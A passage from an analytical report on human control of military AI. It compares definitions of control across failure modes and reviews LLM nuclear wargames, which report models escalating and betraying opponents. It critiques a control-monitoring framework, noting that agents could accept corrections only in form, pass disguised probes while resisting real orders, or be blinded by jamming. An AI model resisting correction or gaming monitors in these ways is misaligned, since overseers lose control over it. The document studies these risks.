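These measures have drawbacks. Wider access to powerful models also gives more people a chance to misuse them, and an order that needs several approvals, such as a nuclear launch that requires two officers to act together, can fail in more ways. Divided control is easiest to justify for actions that are rarely urgent, such as retraining a military model or changing whose orders it accepts, and harder to justify for missile defence, where a ship may have only seconds to fire.

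NSPM-11 takes away suppliers' ability to disable or modify military AI. This makes it harder for a company's leaders, or a rogue employee, to turn that AI against the government. But if officials were misusing the same systems to stay in power, the supplier could not lawfully switch them off without those officials' approval.

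## Failure modes that each definition misses

A commander, a weapons reviewer, a treaty lawyer and an alignment researcher could examine the same incident and disagree about whether anyone had lost control. The dangerous cases are failures of control that people relying on a single definition would miss.

The table applies four definitions to seven failures. "Detected" means the event counts as a failure of control under the definition, which also indicates where to look for it. "Partly" means only some forms of the event count, or versions of the definition differ on whether it counts. "Missed" means the event can happen while everyone satisfies the definition. The entries for command doctrine rest mainly on the U.S. Army's and Marine Corps' accounts of control, because a commander keeps formal authority in nearly all of these events.

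| Failure | Command doctrine | Directive 3000.09 | Meaningful human control | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy takes over a system | Partly | Detected | Partly | Partly |
| The link fails and the system faithfully carries out its orders | Detected | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| A person approves an action without understanding it | Partly | Missed | Detected | Partly |
| A system accepts a correction in form but not in effect | Partly | Partly | Partly | Detected |
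| An obedient system carries out an unlawful order | Partly | Missed | Partly | Missed |
| Opposing systems escalate a conflict | Missed | Missed | Missed | Partly |
| People gradually come to depend on a system | Missed | Missed | Partly | Partly |

Each column has one "detected", for the failure that people in that field worry about most. Officers worry about losing radio contact, Pentagon reviewers about enemy interference, treaty campaigners about people who press a button by reflex, and alignment researchers about machines that resist correction.

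### Entries open to dispute

**Enemy takeover.** Alignment research does not fully cover this case because its definitions differ. The EU's wording covers it, since the operator can no longer direct the system. The *International AI Safety Report* requires a system to be outside anyone's control, and a hijacked drone is under the enemy's control. Doctrine is rated only "partly" because a skilled hijacker would keep sending the headquarters normal-looking video.

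**Uninformed approval.** The directive requires trained operators and an interface they can understand, but its central rule is that a weapon's design must allow human judgement. A weapon complies even if nobody exercises that judgement. An operator's selection of a target also makes a weapon semi-autonomous and exempts it from the senior reviews, so even a careless selection can help a weapon qualify for less scrutiny.

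**Correction in form only.** "Detected" describes the definition of corrigibility and not the available tests, which a system might recognise and pass.

**The unlawful order.** An agent that fires on shipwrecked sailors because an officer told it to is obedient, and it may be perfectly corrigible. Law-following AI is a proposal to make agents refuse such orders. Under the directive's test, this is not an unintended engagement, because the agent hit the people its commander meant to hit. Military lawyers would object, but on grounds other than control. Doctrine covers this case slightly better because no commander has the authority to order a crime.

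**Gradual dependence.** A definition based on feedback misses growing dependence on software because the feedback can come from the software itself. Annett and Giordano warn that the data systems behind a decision also report its effects, so a headquarters infers outcomes instead of observing them. The reports keep arriving and look good even as dependence grows. The directive requires new reviews when a weapon or its surroundings change, but not when its operators forget how to work without it.

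### Escalation with both sides in control

Suppose two armies face each other across a border, and each lets software return artillery fire. An officer on each side has restricted the guns to firing at guns that have fired on them, in one sector, until noon. A stray shell starts an exchange. Every later shell goes where the officer on that side intended, both headquarters receive reports, and either system would stop if told to. By noon the two countries are in a war that neither government wanted.

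If one army answers each salvo with *a* times as much fire as it received, and the other with *b* times as much, the volume of fire changes by a factor of *ab* over each full exchange. If both armies use 1.2, it grows by 44 per cent per exchange and is 38 times as heavy after ten. Restraint by one commander may not be enough, because each controls only one factor, and 0.9 × 1.2 is still 1.08. Fire can grow even when both sides intend restraint. If each army returns 95 per cent of the fire it thinks it has received, but overestimates that fire by 10 per cent, its real factor is about 1.05.

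In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a biology book on Amazon above $23 million. One program priced its seller's copy slightly below the rival's, and the rival's program priced its copy about 27 per cent above the first. Both programs were doing what their owners had set them to do.

Hostile governments have often kept clashes small, partly because their leaders had hours or days to talk and hold back. Software that answers fire within seconds removes that time. One could object that nobody has lost control here, because neither army ever controlled the other, and the U.S. Marine Corps calls it a delusion to think that a commander controls the enemy. But in the terms of Chin and colleagues' general account, the two governments together might have a system that can reliably keep the clash small, even though neither army has one alone.

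Alignment research partly covers the artillery case because the Playbook's middle category includes a border war between AI systems that governments struggle to disconnect. In the artillery case, disconnecting is easy, but if one side does it first, its guns stop while the enemy's are still firing. The case therefore doesn't meet the Playbook's test for persistence unless fear of the enemy counts as an obstacle to switching off.

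Arms control deals with outcomes that two enemies can avoid only together. Fujimoto and Benz note that it assumes war is not zero-sum, so adversaries can both gain from limits. They think its current methods are unprepared for advanced AI, partly because AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They also discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, argue that Western rules on human control are strategically defensible only alongside international commitments that outsiders can verify. The artillery example supports part of this argument, because an army that lowers its own factor to 0.9 slows the escalation but ends it only if the enemy's factor stays below about 1.11.

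### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Most evidence on how AI systems escalate against each other comes from simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, which the models saw as descriptions without numbers ranking them.

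In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic attack. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear actions, a category that includes threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

The outcome depended on which models were paired as well as on each model. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini threatened strategic nuclear strikes in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. GPT-5.2 also escalated much further under deadlines. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. In two of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini just after Gemini had cited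 GPT-5.2's record of restraint. An army that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly underestimated how far it would escalate under a deadline.

Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that an accident rule turned into all-out war. Under that rule, a nuclear action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder, and only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. Those two wars differ from the artillery exchange because a leader who orders a final warning and gets a full nuclear strike has lost control of the country's own forces. Directive 3000.09 would probably call the result an unintended engagement. The gap in the table concerns games in which both sides got what they had chosen and the crisis grew anyway.

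### Criticism of the wargames

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the accidents could only make an action more aggressive. The 21 games had 46 accidents, and Payne's totals for each model include their results. This is a fair objection to the totals, and a serious one to Payne's remark that GPT-5.2 had "proved willing" to reach the top of the escalation ladder.

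Two findings that share the figure of 95 per cent also cause some confusion. Both sides signalled nuclear intentions in 95 per cent of games, the figure in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Neither means that the models chose nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of their actions. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear strikes on military sites, or anything worse, in at most 11 per cent of its actions.

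The scoring may matter more than the accidents. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so refusing to concede was partly a sensible response to the rules. Boldness sometimes succeeds in real crises too, but real leaders can also gain by settling.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that games between models provide data only about models. They also suggest, plausibly, that the models are aggressive because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while leaders voice their doubts in private, where they don't become training data. This is a strong objection to using such games to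 predict what a president would do. It is a weaker objection to using them to study how two software systems would affect each other, although in any crisis soon, people would presumably still make the decisions and software would advise them.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models as advisers in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The researchers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* lists Scale AI among the contractors on Thunderforge, a Pentagon project for AI-assisted planning. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

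The results appear to show much less escalation than Payne's. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of responses. But each response was a single decision, and the risk accumulates over repeated decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions between two players. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 48 per cent (1 − 0.98³²). That is still far below Payne's 95 per cent, so the rules of his game, its opponents or its choice of models must account for much of the difference.

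The advice also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues, who had no human answers for comparison, caution that such differences may reflect the countries' real strategies. The format also left out options such as private signalling or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19 per cent of the time.

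Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, the nuclear power was already winning and did not need to strike, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs. The rate rose to 93 per cent when the prompt added an instruction to reason in English, but was 37 per cent when the instruction specified Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese text reflects more of the memory of nuclear suffering, though the experiment cannot establish that. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

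More hopefully, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that letting the agents communicate reduced conflict by 22.5 percentage points. The paper warns against treating language models as stand-ins for human decision-makers.

These experiments give good reason to doubt that an army can predict an exchange by testing only its own system, because the same model behaved very differently when the opponent, deadline or language changed. They are a poor guide, however, to how often a real crisis would turn nuclear.

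### *The Controllability Trap*

Sahoo's *The Controllability Trap* takes corrigibility and related ideas from alignment research and turns them into measurements for a military commander. It starts from six ways in which people can lose control of AI agents, and gives each one a measure:

1. **Interpretive divergence.** The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it. Testers compare the two meanings before deployment.
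2. **Correction absorption.** The agent accepts a correction but fits it into its existing plan and changes little. The Correction Impact Ratio measures this.
3. **Belief resistance.** The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's word. The measure is the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any important question.
4. **Commitment irreversibility.** Minor actions, each with permission, add up to something that nobody can undo. Each action uses up part of a budget that the commander sets, and the agent must pause when the budget runs out.
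5. **State divergence.** The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date. The measure is the time since their last successful check-in.
6. **Cascade severance.** One compromised agent in a swarm behaves oddly, the others become defensive, and their defensiveness looks odd in turn. The measure is the share of agents that still respond and behave as ordered.

The Correction Impact Ratio is the change in behaviour that a correction produced, divided by the change the operator intended. If an operator tells a drone to move all its sensors away from a building and it moves half of them, the ratio is 0.5. Before deployment, an agent would have to score at least 0.9 on large corrections, such as an order to abort, and 0.6 on moderate ones.

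During a mission, software converts the six measures to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the lowest as the Control Quality Score. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander watches more closely. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, they may only hold position and protect themselves, and below 0.2, they return home, hold position or power down. Software outside the agents enforces these limits, so their reasoning cannot override them. The system also checks that the agents still respond by sending control probes, small corrections disguised as routine commands.

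### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a contested river crossing. The score equals the lowest measure, which is 0.92 at the start.

After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data about a valuable target nearby. Three drones treat the data as real, but the operator has not endorsed that assessment. The score falls to 0.64, and the commander orders more frequent check-ins and sends the three drones a probe.

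Five minutes later, the commander tells the drones to disregard the target. Two comply fully, but another acknowledges the order and shifts only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target, a ratio of 0.4. The gap in beliefs has also widened, and the score drops to 0.58, which restricts all eight drones to reversible actions.

At 33 minutes the commander resets the stubborn drone's beliefs about the target, and the drone rebuilds them from approved sources. The score recovers to 0.71, then reaches 0.86 after a scheduled check-in at 45 minutes.

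### Testing the score

Taking the lowest of the six measures is a sound precaution. Their average at 28 minutes was 0.78, which would have left the drones free to take irreversible actions. But using the lowest measure also makes false dips more likely. If each measure had an independent 2 per cent chance of a false dip at each check, the score would dip falsely at about 11 per cent of checks (1 − 0.98⁶).

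No field data supports the framework. Sahoo chose both the scenario's numbers and the thresholds, and acknowledges that the measures need calibration against real tests. The scenario shows how much such choices matter. Sahoo divides the Correction Impact Ratio by a target to put it on the common scale. The figures for the start and for minute 33 imply a target of 1, but at minute 28 the target is 0.6, which turns a ratio of 0.4 into a measure of 0.67. With a target of 1 throughout, the score would have been 0.40, on the edge of the next level of restrictions. At 0.67 the measure also stays above its alert threshold of 0.6, so the drone that only pretended to comply would not have triggered the alert designed to detect it. The swarm faced restrictions only because of the gap in beliefs.

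The recovery to 0.86 is also hard to explain. The irreversibility measure stood at 0.71 at minute 33, so 29 per cent of the budget was gone. Because irreversible actions cannot be undone, the measure can reach 0.86 only if the commander resets the count or more than doubles the budget. Neither step would give anyone more control.

The ratio works only if someone can measure the intended change, which is easy for sensor time but hard for an order to be more careful near a village. As Sahoo defines it, the ratio also compares only the size of the two changes, not their direction, so a drone told to move a kilometre north that flies a kilometre south scores a perfect 1. A more careful formula could fix that. The threshold for large corrections is harder to defend, because a ratio of 0.9 on an order to cease fire could mean that the system still fires one shot in ten.

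A deeper weakness of probes is that a system could recognise one, pass it and still resist real corrections. Because probes are inconsequential by design, an agent that gives way on trivial matters and resists on important ones would pass every probe, even without recognising any.

An enemy could also attack the score. Sahoo calls this "denial of governance" and suggests varying the thresholds at random and keeping them secret. That may help against false data, but it does little against jamming, which stops the check-ins themselves. If the longest permissible gap between check-ins is 60 minutes, a jammed swarm's score would fall below 0.6 after 24 minutes and below 0.2 after 48. The swarm would then have to stop its mission even if every drone was carrying out its orders perfectly. That may be acceptable for a patrol, but a commander who bought autonomous weapons because they keep fighting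 under jamming would probably switch the rule off.

### Which rows it would fill

The framework would help most with corrections that a system only appears to accept. It gives officers and weapons reviewers a number based on behaviour during the mission rather than on a test months earlier. It also detects a lost link through missing check-ins. It offers partial protection against enemy takeover. Recording the source of each belief helps with false data, but an enemy who fully controlled a drone could answer the framework's probes.

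Uninformed approval may improve the score. The belief measure compares the agent's confidence with the operator's, so an operator who adopts whatever the agent reports produces no gap, and automation bias would look like excellent control. An unlawful order that the agent carries out promptly also receives the highest score, unless it breaks a safety constraint that the developers built in.

In the artillery exchange, both armies could score above 0.9 until noon. The irreversibility budget might force a pause, but a commander under fire has good reason to enlarge it. Sahoo proposes an international system for reporting incidents, modelled on the one in aviation, so that other states are less likely to mistake a loss of control for a deliberate attack. Such reports would address the situation in Payne's games where only one side knew an escalation was accidental, provided the enemy receives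 them in time and believes them.

The six measures also miss gradual dependence on AI, because none of them tracks whether the operators could still do the job themselves. The dashboard would add to the operators' workload, so Sahoo suggests studying arrangements in which AI handles the routine monitoring. Such arrangements could deepen the dependence.

### Official efforts to join the fields

In 2025 Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, observed that AI researchers talk about alignment and emergent behaviour while diplomats talk about norms and humanitarian law, and that the two vocabularies rarely overlap. It saw some promise in REAIM, a series of international meetings on military AI for policy and technical experts, but did not expect it to produce a formal agreement.

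The most direct official attempt is in American law. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) told the Pentagon to set up a committee by 1 April 2026 on advanced AI, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. The committee must develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such systems, and assess how commanders can maintain oversight of mission command when they use AI and whether people can override it. The same clause therefore covers mission command, a concept from doctrine, and human override, a concept from alignment research. The strategy must also set out ethical, policy and technical guardrails to keep "appropriate human decision making", which echoes Directive 3000.09.

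The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs jointly lead the committee. Its required members include most of the officials who review autonomous weapons, but not the under secretary for policy, who takes part in both of the directive's senior reviews. The defense secretary may add others, but the law does not require any member from outside the department, such as an alignment researcher or a diplomat.

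The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public. The committee expires at the end of that year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the department had set it up, though the law does not require an announcement. The law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own, and it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues think it could prompt useful preparation, or become a formality if its busy members delegate the work to junior staff.

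A companion provision, section 1533, requires the department to have a standard framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so software that helps a few dozen officers interpret nuclear warnings could be excluded. An amendment filed in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the work of the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

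Pentagon leaders have also used the vocabulary of alignment, but to argue for speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth treats misalignment as a risk the department can accept to stay ahead of its rivals. The steering committee must also study those rivals' AI and find ways to counter it. Its listed duties do not include studying what would happen if American and enemy systems began to respond to each other.
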